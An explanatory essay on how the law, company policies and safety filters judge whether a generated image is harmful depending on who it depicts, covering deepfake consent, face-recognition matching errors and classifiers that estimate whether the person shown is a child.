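# Who Decides Whether an Image Is Harmful When the Harm Depends on Who Is Depicted

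## Why the depicted person changes the judgment

Image generators make pictures from written descriptions or alter uploaded photographs. The companies that run them forbid some pictures, and lawmakers have criminalized some. Often the rule depends only on what the picture shows. For example, a severed limb counts as gore no matter whose it is. But for a large class of pictures, the rule depends on who is shown. These cases involve a user, who asks for the picture, a viewer, who sees it, and a depicted person, whom it shows or appears to show.

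### One request, five people

An ordinary request might be for a photorealistic picture (one that could pass for a photograph) of a person in swimwear on a beach. The picture would contain no nudity or violence, but whether it is harmful can depend on who the person is.

If the beach picture shows a head of state, the people wronged are mostly viewers, who may believe she went on holiday during a crisis at home, though the picture might also be a joke that voters are entitled to make. If it shows a private adult, such as the user's colleague, she is the one wronged, because she never agreed to appear half-dressed in front of the office. If it shows a 15-year-old, the user may be making a sexual image of a child, who cannot consent to one, and that may be a serious crime depending on the pose and the country. An invented adult has no feelings or reputation to hurt, so the main worry is that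 someone will pass her off as real, for instance to defraud people on a dating site. A picture of a cartoon character on a beach is probably harmless, unless the character is a child and the picture is sexual.

The head of state is a public figure, a person whose role or fame gives others a recognised interest in depicting and discussing them. Any other real person is a private individual. The boundary between the two categories varies by law and by company.

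Companies write rules that depend on these differences. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures made with its chatbot Grok, the social media platform X said it had blocked Grok from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", DW reported. The rule covers only real people, so it doesn't apply to a picture of an invented woman in the same bikini.

Efforts to protect the depicted person can easily turn into controls on the user, which may not protect that person. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn clothed photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which circulated in group chats. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children and AI, argues that no control based on who the user is could have protected the girls, because they never used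 the app. This is slightly too strong, since an age limit might have stopped the students who used it, although it would not have stopped an adult with the same photographs.

### Four kinds of harm

Objections to pictures like these tend not to distinguish between harm to the depicted person, to people who believe the picture, to a group, and to the viewer.

Interviews give the closest view of what happens to the depicted person. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian adults who had been the targets of fabricated sexual images and 10 who had made, shared or threatened to make them. The targets described shame, anxiety and fear for their safety. One learned that her manager had mistaken a fake subscription page in her name for her side job. Several described having to prove that the picture was fake, a burden that people whose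 real photographs leak do not have. "How do you prove that it's not real?" one of them asked. A sample of 25 volunteers cannot show how common these experiences are, but it does show what kind of injury is at issue.

People who believe the picture suffer a different harm, and most of the worry about political deepfakes is about this one. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording, made or altered by software, that shows a real person in something that did not happen. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, calls the harm to viewers epistemic, meaning that it damages what they know. Viewers come to believe false things, and once fakes are common they may also stop believing genuine recordings. Labels help less than one would hope. Flynn and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept relying on a deepfake after learning that it was fabricated.

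A fake image can harm the person in it even when almost nobody believes it. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) describes how enemies of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub circulated a fake pornographic video of her in 2018. Few people believed it, but it still brought her a torrent of abuse and rape threats.

Mahr focuses on the harm to women as a group. The developers of DeepNude, a defunct app that turned photographs of clothed people into nudes, trained it exclusively on women's bodies, so it could produce realistic nudes only of women. Mahr argues that such tools punish women for being visible in public life. A parallel argument about children is that fabricated abuse images encourage viewers to abuse children who appear in no picture. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, is sympathetic to arguments of this type but points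 out that researchers have found it very hard to show that consuming pornography leads people to do harm. The claim that these tools target women is better supported than the prediction that viewers will go on to abuse children.

An image can also harm its viewer, but this harm depends very little on who is depicted. Older obscenity law was based on the assumption that certain pictures deprave whoever looks at them, while a modern moderator would more likely worry about distress.

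### Facts outside the picture

Most image-safety categories suit that last harm best, because they describe what a viewer would see. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) presents a safety filter from Google, software that scores an image or a request so that a company can block it. Its three categories are sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FVH-Bench* that research on image generators has also mostly dealt with pornography, graphic violence and hateful expression. Software can look for all of these in the pixels. But the pixels can't establish whether the woman on the beach exists, how old she is or whether she agreed, since two identical pictures can differ in all three.

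The law depends heavily on those outside facts. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reviews the offences in England and Wales and in the United States. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of an adult that someone made or shared without that adult's consent. The adult must be real and identifiable, meaning that someone could recognise them from the image or from what accompanies it. A person's likeness is the set of features that make them recognisable, above all the face. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which investigators find an AI-generated intimate image of a woman in a place where possessing NCII is illegal. The image may be evidence of a crime if the woman is real, but it is not NCII if she is fictional, and the investigators may be unable to tell which from the image alone.

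Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is never consensual, and in some jurisdictions it includes images in which no real child appears. Whether the depicted person exists may therefore make no difference when the image shows a child, even though it can settle the case for an adult.

Some filter designers have begun to write rules that depend on who is depicted. A sample policy in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) allows a political cartoon that insults a public figure and forbids doctored images meant to humiliate a specific user. But the forbidden example also includes calls for others to harass that user, so the two examples differ in more than their target.

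### Authority over one's image

Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that a fabricated picture can wrong the person in it even if it deceives nobody and only its maker ever sees it. He starts from a case in the earlier literature. B takes ordinary photographs that A has posted of herself online and uses software to make a pornographic deepfake of her, in conditions which guarantee that A will never find out and that no one else can ever see the file. A's reputation, career and peace of mind are unaffected. Kirkpatrick thinks most people would still say that B has wronged her, and if they are right, harm cannot fully explain why.

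Other explanations do not fit this case well either. Privacy does not explain the wrong, because the photographs were public and the sexual scene never took place, so B has exposed no private fact. Nor does damage to A's standing among other people, because no one else is involved. The oppression of women explains a good deal about who gets targeted and why it is so serious, but Kirkpatrick expects most people to think B would also have wronged a rich and powerful man.

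Philosophers call such an act a bare wronging, and the standard example is trespass. Someone who walks through your house while you are out and disturbs nothing has still wronged you, because you have the authority to decide who comes in. Kirkpatrick proposes that people have a similar authority over their face and voice, and that it matters to them, for its own sake, to decide who may use these to produce a performance they never gave.

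He supports this with the example of a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and intends to pay. B steals the chequebook, forges A's signature and writes himself a cheque for exactly £50. The amount is correct, but B has still wronged A, because only A had the standing to sign. On this view, labelling a deepfake "AI-generated" does not remove the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery does not make the signature genuine. It also follows that the person depicted can consent, as when a patient who is losing her speech lets doctors recreate her voice. A company that accepted this view would let users depict people only after those people agreed (opt-in), rather than until they objected (opt-out).

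An obvious objection is that this forbids far too much. Kirkpatrick himself considers four cases: a customer shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger, a hobbyist uses a public photograph to paint a celebrity in oils, an animator draws a crude caricature of a politician, and someone looks at a yearbook photograph and has a private sexual fantasy. Nobody asks permission in these cases, yet none of the acts seems to wrong the person depicted.

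He answers that the painter and the animator depict, while deepfake software simulates. A painter interprets the celebrity with her own eye and skill, and the result is a statement about him. The software uses his facial features as raw material and makes him perform. A deepfake also differs from a fantasy, which stays in the head, because even a hidden file is an object that people can have shared rules about.

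The answer about fantasy is fairly convincing. The Prindle Institute's *The Wrong of Explicit Simulated Depictions* adds the plainer reason that a file can spread, unlike a mental image. That covers nearly all real cases, though not Kirkpatrick's sealed one. The answer about painting is weaker, because it depends entirely on how the picture was made. A skilled painter could produce a photorealistic nude of a colleague from a holiday snapshot, and it is hard to see why the colleague should mind it less than a generated one. The view also seems to condemn a satirist who uses an image generator to caricature the prime minister, while clearing the animator who used a pen. Kirkpatrick also concedes that some people regard a private deepfake as a fantasy aided by better technology. He calls this disagreement a stalemate and offers his account to those who already share the intuition.

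Benn's rival account fits the painter's case better because it is based on what the picture is for. She argues that pornography of a person requires that person's consent, and that a picture can be "of" someone either because it looks like them or because it derives from a photograph of them, even if no one could recognise them in the result. Chance resemblance is not enough. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace Winston Churchill's face, an example Benn takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, it has not drawn Churchill. This point will matter for invented people who look like a real person. Context also matters. An innocent photograph of a woman in a bikini becomes pornography when someone posts it on a hard-core site, and her consent is then necessary even though the image itself is unchanged. On this account, the painted nude wrongs the colleague, while the caricature raises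 no such issue.

How bad the wrong is depends on more than consent. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, compares a pornographic deepfake of Giorgia Meloni, Italy's prime minister, with a deepfake of her eating an apple. She agreed to neither, yet nearly everyone thinks the pornographic one is far worse, so missing consent cannot explain the difference. Räsänen concludes that people who treat sex as special here will struggle to defend paid online sex work, which treats it as ordinary. That seems too quick, since someone can believe that sex matters a great deal and for that reason leave the choice to each adult. But the comparison is a useful test for any rule about images, because a rule that considers only who is depicted and whether she agreed will treat both deepfakes alike.

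### The deciders, in order

Seven kinds of decider may have a say over a single picture, roughly in this sequence:

1. The legislature defines the crimes, before any particular picture exists. In England and Wales it is an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, while US federal law on NCII covers distribution and leaves creation alone, as Mai and colleagues set out. Parliament has in effect sided with Kirkpatrick about the private deepfake, and Congress has not.
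2. Policy staff at a company write the guideline, the instructions by which raters, moderators or a model decide whether an image breaks a rule.
3. A rater, whom the company pays or recruits to label images, applies the guideline to examples, often knowing nothing about the depicted person beyond what is on the screen.
4. The safety filter scores new requests and images automatically.
5. The depicted person can complain once the picture exists, provided she hears of it.
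6. A regulator checks that companies meet their duties. Ofcom does this in the UK. In the US the Federal Trade Commission enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid removal request.
7. A court, or an appeal board that a company has set up, takes the disputes that are left.

The depicted person knows better than anyone whether she agreed, and she comes fifth.

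### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can block too much or too little, and people who build filters measure these errors with precision and recall. Suppose a filter checks ten versions of the beach picture. Four show real women who never agreed, and the rules forbid them. Six show invented adults, and the rules allow them. The filter compares the faces with photographs of real people, gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and blocks everything above a threshold of 0.5. It blocks five pictures, three of them forbidden. Precision is the share of blocked pictures that are forbidden, here three out of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of forbidden pictures that the filter blocks, here three out of four, or 75%. The two allowed pictures it blocked are over-refusals. If the company raises the threshold to 0.8 and only two pictures score that high, both forbidden, precision rises to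 100% and recall falls to 50%.

A filter that measures only bare skin cannot make even this trade-off. All ten pictures get the same score, so every threshold blocks either all of them, with 100% recall and 40% precision, or none.

Something close to that happens with real filters when the harm isn't obvious from the image. Zhu and colleagues tested several filters on 500 harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same types. The harm came from how people could use the images, such as passing off a forged record as real, rather than from whom they depicted. The filter from *ShieldGemma 2* flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the harmless ones, about the same as flagging one image in eighteen at random.

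## Is a real, identifiable person shown?

Someone has to decide whether the woman on the beach is real and whether the picture shows her before anyone can ask whether she agreed to it. That decision depends on what counts as showing a person, which American and British lawmakers have approached quite differently.

### The wording of the law

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which covers intimate images published without consent, sets two conditions for an "identifiable individual". The person must appear in the image "in whole or in part", and their "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic", such as a unique birthmark, must be "displayed in connection with" it. Nobody needs to have recognised them. The phrase "in connection with" also seems to cover features shown outside the image, so a faceless nude next to the person's ordinary profile photograph could qualify.

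An image made with software counts as a "digital forgery" only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Congress did not say how well this reasonable person knows the person depicted. A stranger can judge only whether the picture could pass for a photograph, while the person's sister can also judge whether the likeness is accurate. A clumsy likeness might fool the stranger but not the sister, though the sister is also more likely to realise whom it was meant to show.

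Parliament did not define an identifiable person in its offence for England and Wales. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 6 February 2026, makes it a crime to create a "purported intimate image" of another adult without consent. The term means an image that "appears to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person". The older offence of sharing such images, in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, similarly requires that the photograph "shows, or appears to show, another person". Neither provision specifies to whom the image must appear to show that person.

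In the sexual offences part of the 2003 Act, an "image of a person" normally includes an image of an imaginary person. The 2025 amendment makes an exception for the new creation offence, so that offence does not cover images of invented adults.

The same amendment created a separate offence of requesting an intimate image of someone without her consent, even if no one makes the image. This avoids much of the difficulty of deciding whom an image shows. If a user asks for a nude of a colleague by name, the request establishes whom he meant, and no one has to judge how closely the image resembles her.

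Commercial law is broader than the federal definition of an identifiable individual, which does not mention names. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Is This Real?* (2026), describes the American right of publicity as protection against unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. An advertiser could therefore violate this right by using only a person's name without permission.

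Mai and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and MIT, point out that existing guidance does not specify how similar a generated image must be to a person, which features count, or whether automated tools need to reach the same decisions as a human investigator. Whoever applies the guidance has to settle these questions. How much this matters depends on how the user made the picture. A face swap puts one person's face into a picture of another, so it always contains a real likeness. A picture generated from words alone may show no real person, or may show most of a real person's face.

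### From a face to a score

Face recognition software addresses the narrower question of whether two photographs show the same person. It finds the face in each photograph, and a neural network then converts each face into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar vectors for photographs of different people.

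The software compares two vectors by multiplying their corresponding numbers, adding up the products and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result, called cosine similarity, lies between −1 and 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has only two numbers and a length of 1. Anna's passport photograph becomes (0.8, 0.6) and her holiday photograph (0.6, 0.8), so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A stranger's photograph becomes (−0.6, 0.8), so its similarity to the passport photograph is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the software classifies the first pair as the same person and the second pair as different people.

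Operators choose the threshold by testing many pairs of different people and measuring the false-match rate, which is how often a pair scores above the threshold. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, used a false-match rate of one in a thousand, which the EU border agency Frontex recommends as an operational minimum. One of their recognition models met that rate with a similarity threshold of only 0.23.

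Similarity scores also can't be compared across face recognition programs. In examples from NIST, the US standards institute that benchmarks this software, a score of 0.4118 for a pair of photographs was a strong match under a 2025 algorithm, while 0.562 was a failed match under a 2014 algorithm. A third algorithm scored a strong match as 6,803.72. A guideline that defined a likeness as "80% similar" would be meaningless unless it also named the software.

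### Searching a large gallery

To put a name to an unknown face, the software compares it with every face in a gallery of named photographs. Each comparison is another chance of a mistake, so

expected false matches = gallery size × false-match rate.

With a gallery of 100 million faces and a false-match rate of one in a million, the software will return 100 wrong people on average. If the woman on the beach is real and the software finds her in the gallery, she is one of about 101 names, so precision is about 1%. If she is invented, all the names are wrong.

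The true match will usually score highest, but an invented woman also has a highest-scoring match, so somebody has to decide whether the top match is good enough. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that larger galleries tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar-looking people. Police have the same problem when the person they want is not in their gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) connects false arrests to this situation and calls a score threshold the naive way to detect it.

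The formula gives an average, while the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false-match rate and *N* is the gallery size. For 100 million faces, that probability is practically 100%. When *f* × *N* is far below 1, the probability is roughly *f* × *N*. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives this approximation and notes that some algorithms do not scale this way.

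False-positive rates also vary by group. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, they are often more than 100 times higher for the group an algorithm serves worst than for the group it serves best. In the example above, a rate 100 times higher would produce 10,000 wrong names instead of 100.

Having a person check the software's best match works less well than one might hope. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested this with police lineups. They showed participants a face and then six photographs. Some lineups included the person they had seen. In others, the researchers had replaced him with the most similar stranger the software found among 500, 5,000 or 24,000 booking photographs. The larger the gallery, the more often participants picked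 the wrong man, and the more confident they were in that choice. Real galleries run from tens of millions of images to over 70 billion.

Moderators may misidentify people even when they can compare two pictures side by side, which should be easier than remembering a face. Argueta and colleagues cite a study in which professional examiners were right only about 70% of the time when they compared a photograph with the eight most similar passport pictures from a gallery of over a million. A later study found that better software made the examiners' job harder because it supplied more convincing wrong candidates. In 2026 Indiana began to forbid police from holding a lineup based on a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect. A company that blocked pictures based on a face search would benefit from a similar rule.

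### Invented faces that belong to someone

An image generator learns from photographs of real people, so a face that the user thinks is invented might belong to one of them. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) looked for such cases in six collections of generated faces. They compared every generated face with every photograph in the generator's training data and inspected the 1,500 closest pairs for each collection. In all six, several observers agreed unanimously that some of the generated faces showed a person from the training data. The makers of one collection had already tried to remove faces that were too close to the training photographs.

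The problem looked far bigger by the software's standard, because almost every generated face matched somebody in the training data. But the researchers rejected many of the high-scoring pairs after looking at them. Some showed young children, whom both software and people find hard to tell apart. Some contained no face, and others did not look like the same person.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues explain why a match proves little. They compared nine collections of generated faces with several collections of real photographs, including photographs that the generators had never seen. In the two largest comparisons, nearly every generated face matched someone, whether or not the generator had trained on those people. This is unsurprising, because with 4.2 million photographs and a false-match rate of one in a thousand, one would expect 4,200 false matches for each face. That calculation is only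 a guide. For a gallery of 70,000 photographs it gives 70 false matches per face, yet one recognition model found a match for just 1.1% of the faces in one collection, presumably because the researchers had set its threshold on other photographs. Results also varied widely between recognition models. When one collection was compared with photographs of celebrities, one model found matches for 0.3% of the generated faces and another for 97.4%.

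They instead test whether generated faces are closer to real people than real strangers are to each other. A score of 50 means they are equally close, and a higher score suggests the generator has copied somebody. Three of the nine collections scored above 50, at 57, 69 and 93. In the worst one, one in 11 images supposedly showing an invented person were copies of real photographs, and removing them barely lowered the score.

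Invented faces sometimes do belong to real people, but a match in a large gallery is poor evidence that a particular face does. These generators were also built specifically to make faces. For general image generators, Mai and colleagues cite a study that tested 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and recovered near-copies of 109, about 0.03%. That study counted copied images, so it would have missed a copied face in a new pose.

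On Benn's account, a woman whose photograph was in the training data would have a complaint that an accidental double would not, because the picture derives from that photograph. Neither a woman who resembles the picture nor the user is likely to know whether the likeness was copied or accidental.

### Looking alike to a person and to a machine

Even a perfect match by recognition software would not establish whether people recognise someone in a picture. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) introduces a face-replacement method and reports a test in which 42 people compared its results with those of earlier methods. In each trial, raters saw three photographs of the target and two results, and picked the result that looked more like her. One earlier method scored 0.715 on standard recognition software, higher than a real photograph of the target (0.677). Yet in 98% of trials raters preferred the MYSTIQUE version,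 which scored only 0.601. The earlier method had kept most of the jawline of the person whose face was replaced, and recognition software responds little to face shape.

The developers were testing their own method, and they asked raters which of two pictures looked more like a person, not whether either was recognisable. Agreement between raters was only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people who can see three photographs of someone differ this much, a single rater's opinion about a likeness is weak evidence too.

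Researchers have tried to build software that judges facial similarity more as people do. *PerFace* (2025) found that conventional methods struggle to distinguish "completely different" faces from "highly similar but different individuals", a distinction needed for lookalikes. *AlignFace* (2026) presents a similarity measure, modelled on human perception, that matches human judgments better than existing measures. However, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six neural networks with the judgments of 864 people and found that a network trained to identify faces was among those that matched people best.

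I read the statutes above as making human judgment the standard, since a "reasonable person" is not a recognition model, but this reading doesn't settle whose judgment applies.

Friends of the woman on the beach might recognise her even in a poor picture, but a rater who has never met her cannot recognise her in any picture.

### The famous and everyone else

Public figures are much easier to protect with software. Image generators learn famous names together with famous faces, so a filter can look for the name in the request. A company can also compare the finished picture with a small gallery of famous faces. If the gallery covers 10,000 people and the false-match rate is again one in a million per comparison, the filter wrongly blocks about one invented face in a hundred. That is workable, although a service that produced a million invented faces a day would still block 10,000 of them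 by mistake.

To do the same for private individuals, the company would need photographs of everyone. India's national identity system, Aadhaar, comes close. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) reports that it holds biometric data on over 1.4 billion people. With a false match rate of one in a million, a search of that many faces would return about 1,400 wrong people. But a government runs Aadhaar, and privacy law would restrict an image company that wanted to build its own version. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing biometric data to identify people unless they explicitly consent or another listed exception applies, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to get written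 consent before they collect a scan of someone's face.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel report that several large face datasets were gathered from the web without proper consent, and that their creators withdrew them to avoid legal trouble. The photographs can remain in use after withdrawal. The test of *MYSTIQUE*, for example, used faces from a version of VGGFace2, one of the withdrawn datasets.

AI companies have also limited what their assistants do with faces. In 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4 that could read images and was trained to refuse most requests to name people from photographs. These limits protect private individuals from strangers who want to identify them. They also prevent the software from identifying the person in a picture in order to protect that person from being depicted.

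Even a complete gallery of celebrity faces would miss a growing share of the people targeted by fake nudes. Mai and colleagues cite a study of such images on the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

If a private individual supplies a photograph of herself, the software makes one comparison instead of 100 million, and a false-match rate of one in a million is then very good. But she can only do this if she knows about the image, or if she registers her face before anyone makes one.

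### Names, uploads and captions

A company without reference photos of everyone has to rely on other signs that an image shows a real person. The most useful sign is an uploaded photograph. Face swaps and edits start from an existing picture, and a photograph of a person probably shows someone real. The company does not need to know who that person is. X's rule against editing real people into bikinis depends on this kind of sign, and so does a Minnesota law, HF 1606, which prohibits services from letting users "nudify" an image of an identifiable individual.

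An uploaded picture is an imperfect sign that the request involves a real person other than the user. The picture may be generated and show nobody real, or it may be the user's own photograph, and a filter that treats every face as a stranger's will refuse both. Other users train a small add-on file on a few photographs of one person and then generate new pictures of her without uploading anything. Even when a company knows that a real person is involved, it may not act. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swap services, all of which work from pictures of people, in which 70% complied with requests to put a face into a nude image.

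A name in the request is good evidence that the image will show a real, identifiable person when the name is a senator's, but much weaker evidence when it is a colleague's. Thousands of people may share the colleague's name, and a generator that has no pictures of her to work from will draw a stranger. A filter that blocks every full name would also block novelists who want portraits of their characters. Users can also request a famous person without naming her, by mentioning the office she holds or her best-known film.

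Captions, account names and surrounding posts often identify someone better than the picture does. The fake subscription page that misled one woman's manager, for example, was in her name. But this evidence usually appears only after the user has published the picture, so a platform can read it but the company that generated the picture often cannot.

### Partial likeness

The hardest cases are those in which only some of the evidence points to a real person.

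A generated image can resemble a real person by accident or by design. If a user asks for an invented adult and gets someone's double, the English creation offence probably does not apply, because it requires intentionally creating an image of another person. If he asks for a woman who looks exactly like a particular actress, he clearly has the actress in mind, and omitting her name should not help him. The two images could be identical, so a filter that checks only the image has to treat them alike. Identical twins are an even harder case, and NIST runs a separate benchmark for telling them apart.

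Blurring a face hinders recognition software more than it hinders people who know the person. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that recognition models make more errors when faces are distorted, partly hidden or at extreme angles. Someone who knows the woman may still recognise her hair, her posture or her kitchen. A low score for a blurred face is therefore unreliable, and gives a moderator little evidence about whether anyone could identify her.

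A tattoo can identify someone whose face isn't shown, though software that compares only faces would miss it. Congress's wording about a birthmark or "other recognizable feature" seems to cover tattoos, and forensic researchers have used tattoos, skin marks and the patterns of knuckles and veins to identify people in photographs. Mai and colleagues say it is unclear whether these features remain reliable in generated images, since software may alter or invent them. Still, a faithful copy of an unusual tattoo would be quite strong evidence that the user started from a photograph of the person who has it.

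When a picture shows only a body, with no face or distinctive mark, whether it depicts a particular woman depends on how the user made it. A real photograph of her depicts her even if nobody can tell, though she may not meet the American definition of an identifiable person. If software invented the body, nothing in the picture connects it to her.

A caption can link an image to a real person. Suppose someone posts a generated nude of a stranger with a colleague's full name underneath. US federal law requires that the colleague appear at least partly in the image and that a distinguishing characteristic be displayed, and a name probably satisfies neither condition. In England and Wales, a court would have to decide whether a picture can "appear" to be of someone because of the words beneath it. People in her office may well believe it is her, and she will have trouble proving it isn't. A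 company can avoid the legal question by adopting a broader rule that a picture shows a person if the user presents it as that person.

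## Is the depicted person a child?

The woman on the beach might be 17. Her age would matter little in a holiday snapshot, but in a sexual picture it would matter more than her name, her consent or the picture's purpose.

### What a "yes" settles

The legality of a sexual picture of an adult depends on whether she consented to appear in it, but a child cannot consent, and a parent cannot consent for her. The minimum age for appearing in such a picture can be higher than the minimum age for sex. In England and Wales, a 17-year-old may lawfully have sex, but a sexual photograph of her is illegal, with narrow exceptions.

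Fame makes no difference either. A famous 16-year-old has the same protection from sexual images as her classmates, even though a head of state has to put up with many unflattering depictions.

As Mai and colleagues explain, the US Supreme Court held in 2002 that free speech protects purely synthetic images unless they are obscene or depict a real, identifiable child. A work with serious artistic value is not obscene, so that value may give an artist a defence if the child is invented, but not if the child is real.

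The depicted person's identity matters much less because English law forbids photorealistic indecent images of children whether or not the child exists. A moderator can therefore act without finding out whether the child is real.

Whether a user has committed a federal crime can therefore depend on whether the person depicted has turned 18. Someone who makes a fake sexual image of an 18-year-old colleague and keeps it to himself has not broken the federal law on NCII, which covers only distribution, but making the image is a federal crime if she is 17.

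### Actual and apparent age

The most widely accepted international definition of a child is a person under 18. Mai and colleagues sort sexual abuse images by the *perceived* age of the person shown, which is a much less precise criterion.

When an unaltered photograph shows a real person, their date of birth determines whether they count as a child. A sexual photograph of a 17-year-old who looks 25 is CSAM, while one of a 22-year-old who looks 15 is not. A generated person has no date of birth, so the English Protection of Children Act 1978 relies on the impression that a photorealistic fake conveys. If the predominant impression is of a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if the figure has some adult features.

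In a fake made from a real photograph, the person's apparent age can differ from their actual age. If a user puts the face of a 16-year-old classmate onto an adult body and the result looks about 20, anyone judging by appearance would call it a picture of an adult. US federal law covers sexual fakes of an identifiable real child as well as images indistinguishable from a real child, so the classmate's actual age still counts if people can tell who she is.

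The user may well know that the classmate is 16, but the only evidence available to a filter is usually how old she looks. There is better evidence when the request mentions an age or a school year, or names a famous child whose birthday is public. A cautious company would treat someone as a child if she looked under 18 or other evidence suggested that she was. That protects the classmate, but it also stops some adults who look young from using their own photographs.

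### Ordinary pictures of children

Companies also restrict non-sexual pictures of children. When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it prohibited all edits to photorealistic pictures of children, according to its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). This rule would have prevented a father from removing a stranger from the background of a birthday photograph of his child.

This rule is blunt, but it spares the company from having to judge a user's intent, which it is badly placed to do. The father and a malicious classmate can upload the same photograph, and neither has to explain what he will do with the result. OpenAI said it would consider allowing such edits later.

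Users could still generate photorealistic images of children that were not based on an uploaded picture, subject to OpenAI's other rules. They could also generate images of adult public figures, who had to opt out if they objected. Fame therefore made adults easier to depict, because a generator can draw a celebrity from her name alone and OpenAI allowed it. The company tried, however, to block photorealistic images of famous minors altogether.

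### A classifier with three labels

To enforce the editing ban, OpenAI needed software that could detect children in uploaded images. It built this software, the best-documented design of its kind, from an under-18 classifier it already used for Sora, its video generator. The classifier gave each image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child.

Two design choices made "child" the more likely answer. An image with both an adult and a child was supposed to get the label "child", so a family portrait counted as a picture of a child. OpenAI also tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases "child", and acknowledged that the classifier might mistake younger-looking adults for children.

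The classifier was one of several checks. Software from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, compared uploads with known abuse images. If it confirmed a match, OpenAI banned the account and reported the image to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Another Thorn tool looked for uncatalogued abuse images, and a separate filter blocked generated sexual content involving minors. If the classifier mistook an adult in a holiday photograph for a child, the result was a refused edit, which is much less serious than a report.

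OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images, about half of which showed a photorealistic person. Recall was 0.97 for children but only 0.776 for adults. Precision for children was 0.80.

The precision figure is easy to misread, because it depends on how many children are in the pile. The test contained 1,113 photographs of children and 919 of adults. Real uploads probably contain far more adults. Suppose that users upload 10,000 photographs, each of one person, and that 500 of these people are children. If the test rates carry over, the results look like this:

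| | Labelled "child" | Not labelled "child" |
|---|---:|---:|
| 500 children | 485 | 15 |
| 9,500 adults | up to 2,128 | at least 7,372 |

The classifier correctly identifies 485 children (0.97 × 500) and misses 15. It also fails to recognise 22.4% of the adults as adults, or about 2,100 people (0.224 × 9,500). If it treats all of them as children, precision falls from 80% to 19%, so roughly four in five of the people it treats as children are adults.

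The figure of 2,100 is an upper bound because the classifier may have labelled some of the adults "no photorealistic person" rather than as children. But it recognised 99% of the people in the test as people, so it missed only about 20. Even if all 20 were adults, it must have labelled about a fifth of the adults as children, or about 1,900 adults in the example.

OpenAI did not report the ages of the adults in its test. If it deliberately chose many young-looking ones, the real number could also be lower, because a typical batch of uploads, with plenty of people in their forties and sixties, would produce fewer mistakes. Blurred or badly lit uploads would raise the number.

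Whether it is acceptable to miss 15 children and refuse about 2,000 adults depends on what the label is used for. The trade-off seems reasonable when the label only blocks an edit to a photograph, because the adults lose a convenience and each missed child loses one protection but still has the other filters. It would be unacceptable if the label led to a police report.

### What replaced it

OpenAI's newer system relies more on a general model that reads the company's policies. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks the request. A "safety reasoning model" then examines any uploaded images together with the text, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. In principle, such a model can consider a school uniform or a stated age as well as a face.

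It is harder to tell how well this works for children. The card mentions "multiple evaluation stacks for higher-risk categories around minors", but it does not repeat the rule about editing photographs of children or give precision or recall for telling children from adults. OpenAI published such figures for the old classifier, so the two cannot be compared on this task. Among prompts designed to produce forbidden sexual images, 0.52% got one past the filters, compared with 2.07% for the previous version. The difference was not statistically significant, and the card does not separate results for children and adults.

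### Who gets misjudged

Most research on estimating age from faces concerns users rather than depicted people. Websites and shops want to know whether a customer is old enough, and NIST tests age-estimation software for this purpose. Its results show that estimating age is hard even with real people whose dates of birth are known.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested age-estimation software on about 11 million official photographs, including mugshots and visa pictures. In results updated to August 2025, the better algorithms were off by an average of two to three years for people aged 18 to 24. That is a large error when someone is close to a legal age limit.

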